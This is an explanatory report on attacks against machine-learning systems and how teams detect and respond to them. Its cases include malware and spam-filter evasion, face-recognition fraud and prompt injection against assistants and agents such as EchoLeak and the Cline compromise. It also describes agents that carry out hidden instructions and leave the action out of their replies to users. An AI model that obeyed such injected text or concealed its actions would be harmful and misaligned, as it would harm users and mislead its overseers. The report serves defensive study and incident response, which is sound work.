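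Researchers still disagree about why deep networks have this weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves almost linearly close to an input, and found that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a rival idea, that networks rely on features that predict the label well but are brittle and mean nothing to people, and reports no consensus. Theorists were still working on the problem in 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addressed convolutional networks, which are widely used for images. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models, and the gradient attack works on deep ones whatever the reason. Under either explanation, a good score on ordinary test data is weak evidence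 of how a model will handle an input designed to fool it.

### Attacking a model without its weights

Calculating a gradient requires the weights. An attacker who can only send queries can instead change an input slightly, see whether the score falls, keep the changes that help and repeat. This attack may take thousands of queries and is much easier if the service reveals a score as well as a decision.

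The attacker can also train a copy on the model's answers, then prepare the attack on the copy. This works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar things, so a change that fools one will often fool another, which researchers call transfer. In the malware example, suppose the attacker's copy has the right sign for 900 of the 1,000 weights. The attacker then changes 900 features in the right direction and 100 in the wrong one, which lowers the score by 800 × 0.005 = 4, from +3 to −1, and the file still gets through. The attack fails only if the copy gets 800 signs or fewer right.

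With real models, an input designed to fool one may not fool another. When Szegedy and colleagues tried images designed for one network on another, between 2% and 87.1% of them worked, depending on the pair. But an attacker can prepare many inputs on a copy of the target model and needs only one to work. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes MITRE's case studies, describes researchers who altered malware to fool a stand-in model and found that most of the files also got past the real antimalware model, whose defender would see only the finished files.

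### A malware detector and a spam filter

An attacker has to keep changes to an image small if a person is going to look at it, but someone trying to get malware past a scanner can alter the file as much as they like, provided the program still runs.

In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get malware past Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to sort programs into malicious and harmless. Skylight found that the network was biased towards one video game. Adding text from the game to the end of a malicious file changed the file's score enough to avoid detection, and the malware still worked as before. According to Skylight, as quoted by the AI Incident Database, the method succeeded with all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. SC Media reported that the bias came from Cylance's programmers, who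 had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps because the scanner kept flagging them by mistake.

Cylance disputed how general the bypass was. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software flaws, gives a success rate of about 85% as reported and 50% in Cylance's internal tests, and notes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Within three days, Cylance released a patch that removed the most easily manipulated features and added checks for tampering, but the CERT Coordination Center expected that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave attackers enough room to bypass the product.

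Cylance doesn't seem to have found the problem through its own monitoring. The company said it learned of the flaw on 18 July, the day Skylight published its report. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for not warning Cylance first. A scanner raises no alert when it classifies a malicious file as harmless, so a successful bypass looks the same in its records as a clean file.

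The Proofpoint case shows how a copied model can guide an attack. Proofpoint's email filter wrote its scores into message headers, where recipients could read them. Researchers at Silent Break Security, named in PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, collected these scores and trained a copy of the filter on them. They studied the copy to learn which words improved a message's score. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, they then used what they learned to get past the live system.

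Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argues that the danger was small. The copied score was an intermediate one from an engine that detects spam and is not used to block malware, and most customers also used a newer engine that updates scores in real time for each recipient. Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. Its response mentions no alert from its own systems, and the researchers' test messages would have looked like ordinary mail. Its main advice was to reject messages to non-existent addresses before they reach a customer's mail server, because the server's automatic "bounce" replies sent the scores to the sender. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers. Both measures make the filter harder to copy without changing the model.

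### Fraud against face recognition

The face-recognition cases caused real losses. A Chinese government platform used face recognition to confirm the identity of people issuing tax invoices. Biometric Update reports that two people bought high-resolution photographs and personal details on the black market, then animated the photographs so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. According to PromptRiskDB, they fed the video straight to the service with an app that imitates a phone's camera.

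The scheme ran for nearly two years, with each fraud registering on the platform as a successful identity check. Shanghai prosecutors announced the case in January 2021. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* puts the value of the fake invoices at US$76.2 million. That is their face value, which some reports mistake for the pair's earnings.

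These fraudsters didn't need gradients or a copied model. The recognition model correctly matched the face in the video to the face on file, but the system wrongly accepted that a live person was in front of a camera, so a better face-matching model would not have helped. Testers still use this method. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that a team at the biometrics company iProov used face-swapping software and a virtual camera to pass mobile identity checks in a test environment.

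A second system that doesn't rely on the model's output can expose this sort of failure, as it did in a cruder fraud in Wenzhou. Local government employees there clocked in absent colleagues by wearing printed masks of their faces. The attendance system recorded the absent colleagues as present, but surveillance cameras had filmed the masks, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025).

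### Why a language model may obey an email

An attacker may be able to fool a language model just by writing an instruction where the model will read it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. If an employee asks an assistant to summarise an email, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the email's text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give more weight to some parts than to others, but this is a learned tendency that new wording can overcome.

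Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent. It is also hard to tell a model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some of them. If a manager forwards a customer's email and asks an assistant to "deal with this", for example, handling the customer's requests is part of the task.

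Willison lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the assistant can read private information, it reads text that outsiders can write, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, but an assistant that can't send data out can still do other harm, such as deleting files.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads an employee's emails and files, met all three conditions. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and followed the instructions hidden in it. Copilot then put confidential information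 into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, and the request for the image sent the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had several defences, and the attack got past each of them:

| Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions | The email read like a normal business request to a person |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | It didn't recognise one way of writing a link |
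| A list of approved sites from which images could load | An approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other sites |

The victim would have seen an answer that didn't mention the email and contained what looked like a broken image. A network monitor would have recorded a request to a Microsoft address.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, although an attack that looks so normal might not have left much. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle describes EchoLeak as the first "real-world" exploit of its type. The vulnerability was in a real product, but its only known use was Aim Labs' demonstration.

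A year later, in June 2026, Varonis Threat Labs disclosed SearchLeak, another way for outsiders to take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It combined prompt injection with two ordinary web flaws. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* says the victim had to click one link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) adds that the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so phishing filters might not flag it. Microsoft has patched this too. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry, says the attack directly caused harm, but The Next Web describes only what an attacker could have done.

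### How an agent can serve two masters

An agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a command line) may take dozens of steps to complete a task, while its user reads only the final reply. Suppose a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One message, disguised as marketing, contains a hidden instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent does so and summarizes everything else accurately, so the task looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

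*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which most scenarios required participants to make an agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, each against one of 13 models, and succeeded in 8,648 of them, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

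The 0.5% rate includes all the failed attempts that came before an attack that worked. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had been written for, at least half worked again. The rate therefore reflects how hard it is to find an attack, and a business should worry more about how often a known one works. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those collected against the much weaker Qwen3 model worked on Opus. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would do best to prepare the attack on a strong one.

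The participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually lack these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for one-turn attacks of this type. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

An agent can hide an attack unintentionally. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that an agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last, so if the agent ends with the user's own task, the reply may not mention the attacker's. Attackers can also instruct an agent not to mention what it did. In one exercise in MITRE's catalogue, a coding assistant read a shared settings file containing invisible instructions to add an outside script to web pages and leave this out of its replies. This kept the change out of the chat history as well, but anyone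 who compared the files before and after could still see the script.

### Agents attacked in 2026

The best-documented case of the year involves Cline, a company that makes a coding agent. In December 2025, it assigned a Claude-based agent to sort issues, which are problem reports that anyone could file on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent could run commands, and anyone could try to give it orders through an issue's title. The agent had no permission to publish software, but Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the agent shared temporary storage with an automated job that did. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore tamper with that job and reach its credentials.

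| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Security researcher Adnan Khan reports the flaw to Cline, which doesn't act on the report |
| 31 January | An account with a name resembling an official GitHub one opens and closes a series of test issues |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses a credential that Cline had failed to cancel to publish an altered version of its command-line tool |

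The test issues come from a timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. One part of the failure was also silent but had nothing to do with AI. Cline's staff had tried to cancel the credential on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. The management page they checked showed no active credentials, but it didn't list the one they had meant to cancel.

The altered version installed a second program, the AI agent OpenClaw. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and rates the impact as low, but users hadn't agreed to install it, and whoever published the altered version could have chosen a more harmful program. Khan found the original flaw, and the AI Incident Database lists reports on the altered package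 from two outside security firms, StepSecurity and Socket. Cline doesn't say who alerted it to the package.

How the intruder got the credential is less certain. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and the LWN item both report that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed. Cline's post-mortem shows how an injection could have exposed the credential but includes no record of the theft. Khan says he tested the attack only on a copy of Cline's project.

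Other attempts in 2026 came from ordinary businesses. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A user who clicked got the summary, but the link also contained an instruction for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although it changes the assistant's saved notes about the user, not the training data or weights. Users can delete the note only if they know it's there.

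Here the operator found the problem itself, by searching for suspicious links instead of waiting for bad answers. The search counted the companies that tried this, but not the users who received biased advice. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The hidden text is likewise evidence of an attempt, but showing that it worked would require a payment record.

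Outside researchers found most of the flaws in this section. This is partly because researchers publish their discoveries, while a company that catches an attack on its own system often has no reason to disclose it. But in several of these cases, the operator's records would have shown normal operation even during a successful attack.

### Attack, accident, drift or backdoor?

Suppose a bank discovers that its classifier approved 40 fraudulent payments last week. The bank can't tell the cause from the approvals alone. The classifier may have made ordinary mistakes. It may be suffering from drift, meaning the data it receives has changed since training, for example because customers have started using a new type of payment. Someone may have designed the payments to fool it, or someone may have planted a backdoor during training and is now using the trigger.

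| Cause | Pattern of the bad outputs | If the team removes the suspicious part of the input | The same input on a separately trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental error | Scattered, and similar to mistakes found in testing | There may be no such part | May also be wrong, if the case is hard |
| Drift | Growing over weeks, across many customers | There may be no such part | Better, if that model learned from recent data |
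| Adversarial input | Concentrated on cases that benefit someone | The right answer usually returns | Sometimes wrong, because attacks transfer |
| Triggered backdoor | Limited to inputs that share a feature | The right answer usually returns | Usually right, unless the two models share data or weights |

None of these signs is conclusive. If a fraud method spreads from one gang to many, the losses grow gradually across many customers and look like drift. If a second model answers the same input correctly, that suggests a backdoor in the first, but many adversarial inputs also fail to fool a second model. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiment, about four-fifths of the images designed to fool one network did not fool a similar one.

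With a language model, the team can also look for an instruction in the text the model read. If there is none, a false statement is more likely to be an ordinary error. But an instruction doesn't prove an attack. A colleague's email may say "please forward this to the whole team", and an assistant that wrongly obeys has made a mistake without anyone attacking it.

Another test is to add the suspicious feature to new, unrelated inputs. A trigger should work on most of them, whereas a change calculated for one input usually won't. But a shortcut that programmers created by accident can also pass this test. The text from the video game worked on nearly 90% of Skylight's malware samples, even though the shortcut it exploited in Cylance's detector was accidental. Investigators need records of how the model was built to distinguish such a shortcut from one that an attacker planted.

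## How can a team notice a silent failure, and what should it do next?

A team can't investigate a silent failure until it notices one, and average accuracy rarely helps with that. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and the model gets every attacked input wrong. Its overall accuracy is then

0.9999 × 0.95 + 0.0001 × 0 = 0.949905,

which is 0.0095 percentage points below 95%. To measure accuracy, the team has people label a random sample of *n* outputs as right or wrong. The result varies from sample to sample even when nobody is attacking, and 95% of results fall within

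1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / *n*) ≈ 0.427 / √*n*

of the true accuracy. The attack's effect exceeds this margin only if √*n* is more than 0.427 / 0.000095, or about 4,500, so the team needs about 20 million labelled outputs. At 10,000 labels a day, that would take five and a half years.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the team knows that normal accuracy is exactly 95%, and because the measured fall would still be within the margin of error about half the time with 20 million labels.

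The team needs far fewer labels if it samples only the group of cases being attacked. Suppose all the attacks target payments to new overseas accounts, which make up 1 in 1,000 payments. A tenth of that group is then under attack, and accuracy within it falls from 95% to 85.5%. By the same formula, about 20 labels are enough, although 100 would be safer because the formula is rough for small samples. This is a reason to measure accuracy separately for each type of customer, document and action. But a team that checks 200 groups should expect about five to fall below the margin by chance, and the attacker's targets may not match any of the groups.

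### Faults that ordinary tests missed

Routine tests have missed much larger faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs, not attacks, that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but for weeks their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

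Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes were responsible, each affecting a different part of the traffic at different times. The model's weights hadn't changed, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the API was unaffected, so testing the model through the API would not have revealed the problem.

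### Signals that don't rely on the average

The most reliable check is to compare the model's outputs with independent ground truth, meaning records of what happened that the model can't influence. For payments, these might be chargebacks. For a coding agent, they are the files before and after its work, rather than its own account of what it changed. These records can arrive late. If chargebacks take six weeks, an attack can run that long before the first one appears, so a bank might also phone a small random sample of cardholders each day.

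Test cases with known answers give faster results. A program sends them through the live system all day and raises an alarm if the answers get worse. Anthropic said after its 2025 bugs that it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. With 0.8% of requests going to the wrong servers, about eight of 1,000 daily test requests would have reached those servers. Each test would have needed a new session, because follow-up requests tended to stay on the server that took the first one. Test cases are better at detecting malfunctions than at detecting attacks, because they won't include the attacker's input. Adding past attacks to the set will at least show whether an old fix has stopped working.

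A team can set alarms on an agent's actions, which don't depend on recognising the attacker's wording. An alarm can go off when the agent emails an outside address for the first time, opens far more files than its task needs, or puts a long string of characters into a web address. A team can also plant a fake customer record that no honest task would use and set an alarm for when it leaves the company. That alarm should have very few false positives, but it misses any theft that doesn't include the fake record. Lists of approved destinations have gaps too. EchoLeak, for example, sent data through an approved Microsoft service.

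User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Microsoft warns that companies without suitable monitoring may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. A report is more useful if the user agrees to attach the conversation. At Anthropic, for example, privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted. But when an assistant leaks someone's data, that person usually sees nothing to report.

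### Asking a second model

A second model can check the first one's answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and another read the answer. They then measured how much the answer surprised the second model:

surprise = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *pₜ*).

*T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *pₜ* is the probability the second model gave token *t*. The surprise is 2 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gave every token 0.1.

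On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this measure identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the errors were ordinary mistakes, not caused by attacks. On a trivia test, the first model's own uncertainty sometimes worked better.

Agreement between models is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistake, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. A majority vote doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best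 single model scored 90.5%. Disagreement is still a good reason to look more closely. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), disagreement exposed a faulty translation that the system had already accepted.

An attack that fools one model may also fool the model checking it. To reduce this risk, the team can show the checking model only the user's request and the agent's proposed action, not the email or web page that may contain the attack. The checking model can then judge, for example, whether a request to summarise an inbox gives any reason to send a file to a stranger.

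### How much input detectors catch

Many companies run an input detector, a small classifier that reads each email, web page or database record before the agent does and drops anything that looks like an injected instruction. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on tool outputs from simulated agents in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu set each detector to flag 1% of harmless outputs and counted the attacks it caught. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study from eBay, tested four detectors at the same 1% limit on 47,611 examples from several benchmarks.

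Two other studies cover related tasks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. *StepShield* (2026) tests ways to catch agents that go rogue partway through a task.

| Study | Detector | Attacks or rogue cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Horizon-Labs | 82.2% on AgentDojo, 100% on τ-bench | 1% |
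| Liu | PIGuard | 2.1% on AgentDojo, 52.7% on τ-bench | 1% |
| Lan and colleagues | Four detectors | 0.9% to 12.5% | 1% |
| *GuardrailAgent* | Its own, protecting one older model | 93.9% | 1.6% |
| *StepShield* | A language model as judge | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| *StepShield* | Fixed rules | 86% | 78% |

A detector's score depends heavily on the test material, and Liu found that detectors work best on text that resembles their training data. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but its developers had trained it on more than 1,100 BIPIA inputs. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's test but only 1.2% of the attacks in Lan's. The test material probably explains much of this apparent conflict between the two injection studies. About 86% of Lan's attacks came from BIPIA, and the detector caught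 only 10.4% of BIPIA attacks in Liu's test.

False alarms can make a detector unusable. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, including one that read only "Password updated." Because an agent reads several outputs during a task, these false alarms would have blocked 59.8% of tasks. The layered defence in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, often because they contained instructions for people, as technical manuals do. A team should test a detector on its own agent's harmless traffic before relying on a published score.

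The team also needs to consider how rare attacks are. In *StepShield*'s test set, 8.1% of cases were rogue, so about 60% of the judge's alarms were correct. If only 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Detection rates generally fall when attackers know the defence and adapt to it.

### Saving the evidence and finding the cause

A team that notices a problem may still not know what to do about it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops NIST held in 2025 complained that it was unclear what the plan should be once monitoring found an anomaly.

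The team should start by copying the records an investigation needs, such as prompts (including the developer's instructions), outputs, tool calls, human approvals and model versions. It should save the full text of every document the model retrieved, since an attacker can edit or delete the original.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records both the model name a program asked for and the name the provider reported, because the same name may not always refer to the same model version. An agent's records may be in several places. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the agent OpenClaw and found that its session transcripts were the richest evidence. OpenClaw kept its running logs in a temporary folder, which a restart may clear.

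The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests that if full prompts are too sensitive to keep, a company could store hashes of them with the time, user and model. A hash protects privacy and can confirm that someone sent a prompt the team already has, but it can't reveal an unfamiliar attack. Keeping the text with names and secrets removed provides much more useful evidence.

Next, the team looks for what the bad outputs have in common. Besides the signs of attack, drift and backdoors already described, it should check for a software bug, which usually begins with a release and affects particular servers or features. In an attack, the bad outputs occur with certain content or accounts, whichever server handles them. The effects of poisoning appear on every server running the affected model version and go away when the team tries the same inputs on a version trained before the poisoned data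 was added.

These patterns can be hard to see when several causes act at once. Anthropic's three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and together they looked like random degradation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a routine change to how it spread traffic among servers. Keeping one timeline of every change, including those that seem unrelated to the model, helps a team spot such connections.

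### Replaying an answer that keeps changing

To test a suspected cause, the team reruns a saved input and changes one thing at a time, such as the model version or a suspicious document. But the same input may give different outputs even when nothing has changed. Some of this variation is deliberate, because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token.

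Even setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a typical service's output repeatable. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

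The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can affect this order. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

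When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Their first version took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, and its method also works at higher temperatures if each request has a recorded random seed. A team that runs its own model could use a slower, repeatable copy just for investigations, but customers of a commercial API usually can't.

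Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the random seed won't keep a web page or a database from changing, so an agent may still behave differently when rerun. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes three kinds of replay that handle this differently. Investigators can read through the record without running anything, run the model again with the recorded tool results, or repeat the task on live systems. Running the model with recorded results is usually best for investigating an attack, because a live repeat might steal the data again. But if the agent takes a new step, there will be no recorded result for it.

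*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replaying a decision, which means re-running it on its recorded inputs, from asking the model to explain the decision, which produces an explanation invented afterwards.

If the team can't repeat the run exactly, it can replay the input many times and compare rates. If an agent leaks data in 12 of 100 replays with a suspicious email and in none of 100 without it, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. But an attack that fails 20 times in a row could still plausibly work up to 14% of the time. It would have to fail about 300 times in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

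### Counting the outputs already affected

Searching the logs for the known attack gives only a minimum count of affected conversations. Suppose an assistant handled 2 million conversations in three weeks, and a search for the attacker's web address finds 340. To estimate how many attacks the search missed, reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 of the other conversations and find none. With no cases in *n* samples, the 95% upper limit on the share of conversations affected is about 3/*n*, here 0.1%, so as many as 2,000 other conversations could contain the attack.

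The team can lower the limit considerably by sampling only conversations where the attack was possible. If the attack needed an email from outside the company, and only 100,000 of the remaining conversations included one, the same 3,000 reviews would reduce the limit from 2,000 to 100. This works only if the reviewers recognise every affected conversation they see and the team is right about how the attack worked.

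The team should count affected users as well as affected outputs. Anthropic's routing bug affected at most 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in any hour, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

### Containing the attack

Microsoft's responders aim to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases and extend these measures. They then work on the source of the problem.

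| Option | What it stops | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input pattern | Repeats of the known attack | Some harmless requests | Attackers can reword it |
| Remove tools or permissions | The harmful action, however the attacker words the request | Any feature that needs them | The model can still mislead people |
| Send cases to people | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Staff time and delay | Tired reviewers may approve by habit |
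| Switch models | A bug or backdoor in one model | Perhaps some quality | Many attacks also work on other models |
| Shut down | Further harm from the system | The whole service | It can't bring back stolen data |

If an agent can send data or move money, the best first step is usually to remove that ability, because this works even before anyone understands the attack. The Isle of Man guidance suggests making tools read-only, requiring approval for high-impact actions and replacing any credentials the agent used. If the attack came from a document, the team should stop the system from retrieving it. The team may also need to reset an assistant's memory, as CoSAI advises, but should copy it first because it may contain the attacker's instructions.

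People can rarely review everything an agent does. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 40 full-time people. A detector can't always reduce the load enough. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the system missed no more than 1% of attacks only when the detector sent over 91.8% of inputs to a reviewer. The reviewer was another language model, set to be very cautious, and the whole system blocked more than 40% of harmless inputs. Attacks made up 88% of that test set, so the figures would differ in ordinary traffic. It makes more sense to choose what people review based on what the agent is about to do, for example by having them review every payment to a new account.

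A shutdown is justified if the team can't tell which actions are unsafe or can't remove the unsafe ones. An outage of a medical or emergency service may also hurt people, so the team has to compare the harm from stopping with the harm from continuing.

### Why blocking one input rarely fixes the cause

Microsoft calls lists of blocked inputs "a losing proposition as a permanent solution". The malware detector from the previous section shows why. It had 1,000 features, and the attacker needed to lower a file's score by more than 3. A small change to any one feature lowered the score by 0.005, so changing any 601 features was enough. There are more than 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 601 features out of 1,000, and blocking one altered file doesn't block the others.

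Adversarial training tries to fix the model itself. For each training example *x* with correct answer *y*, a program searches for the small change δ that does the most damage, then trains the model to answer correctly anyway. In symbols, it chooses the weights θ that minimise the average of

max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), over all changes δ no larger than ε.

*L* is the loss. The search makes training expensive. If it takes seven steps per example, training needs about eight times as much computation.

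Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images. In 2018, Madry and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. A network with normal training classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly but only 3.5% of attacked ones. After adversarial training, a network of the same design scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a stronger version of the attack. That is a big improvement, but the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

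Certified robustness provides a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed further in 2019, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the classifier's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives that answer for at least a share *p* of noisy copies, where *p* is more than half, no change smaller than

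*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. *R* is the total length of the change across all pixels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is about 1.16. A small attack can't change the result because it is too small to shift most of the noisy copies.

The guarantee is narrow and takes a lot of computation to establish. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against changes of length 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image, shifts brightness by about a third of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. They used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as adding a video game's text to malware, and it has no obvious equivalent for an email that gives an assistant new instructions.

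For language-model agents, Liu describes two kinds of defence that don't rely on spotting an attack. One trains the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads, which makes attacks less likely to work but can't rule them out. The other keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that plans actions. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and another reads the untrusted text but can't call any tools. An email might supply a date for the plan, but it can't add a step that forwards the user's files. The date could be false, though, so the agent can still give a wrong answer while following a safe plan. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

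### Deciding when to restore service

Before restoring a feature, the team should replay the original attack and many variations against the repaired system, then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the attack fails in all 300 replays, its success rate is probably below 1%. That may be good enough for a chatbot that recommends films, but if an attacker can send an assistant 1,000 emails, a 1% rate would allow about ten thefts. For actions that could do serious damage, the team should wait until permissions or the system's design block them altogether.

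Sometimes a team has to restore service without reproducing the fault. Anthropic suspected that one of its 2025 bugs also affected Claude Sonnet 4. It couldn't reproduce the bug there but reversed the change linked to it anyway, which was sensible because the reversal had little downside and Anthropic had confirmed the bug in another model. A team with neither a confirmed cause nor a safe earlier version should keep the dangerous tools switched off.

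The team can restore features in stages. An email assistant might first read and summarise messages for a few employees, then draft replies, then send them with approval, and later send them without it. At each stage, the team should carry out the monitoring that Microsoft recommends after a repair. It should also keep sending its own test attacks, because a quiet period may only mean that the attacker has stopped trying. It should decide beforehand which result would make it switch the feature off again, and who can do that without waiting for a meeting.

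## How often do these incidents happen outside the laboratory?

Nobody has a reliable count. The public collections of AI incidents use different definitions, and they include an attack only if someone noticed and reported it. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, produced one of the few reviews that separate attacks from accidents. Brennen's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) reports that In-Q-Tel examined 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found no attacker in 95% of them, which leaves about eight cases in more than 30 years.

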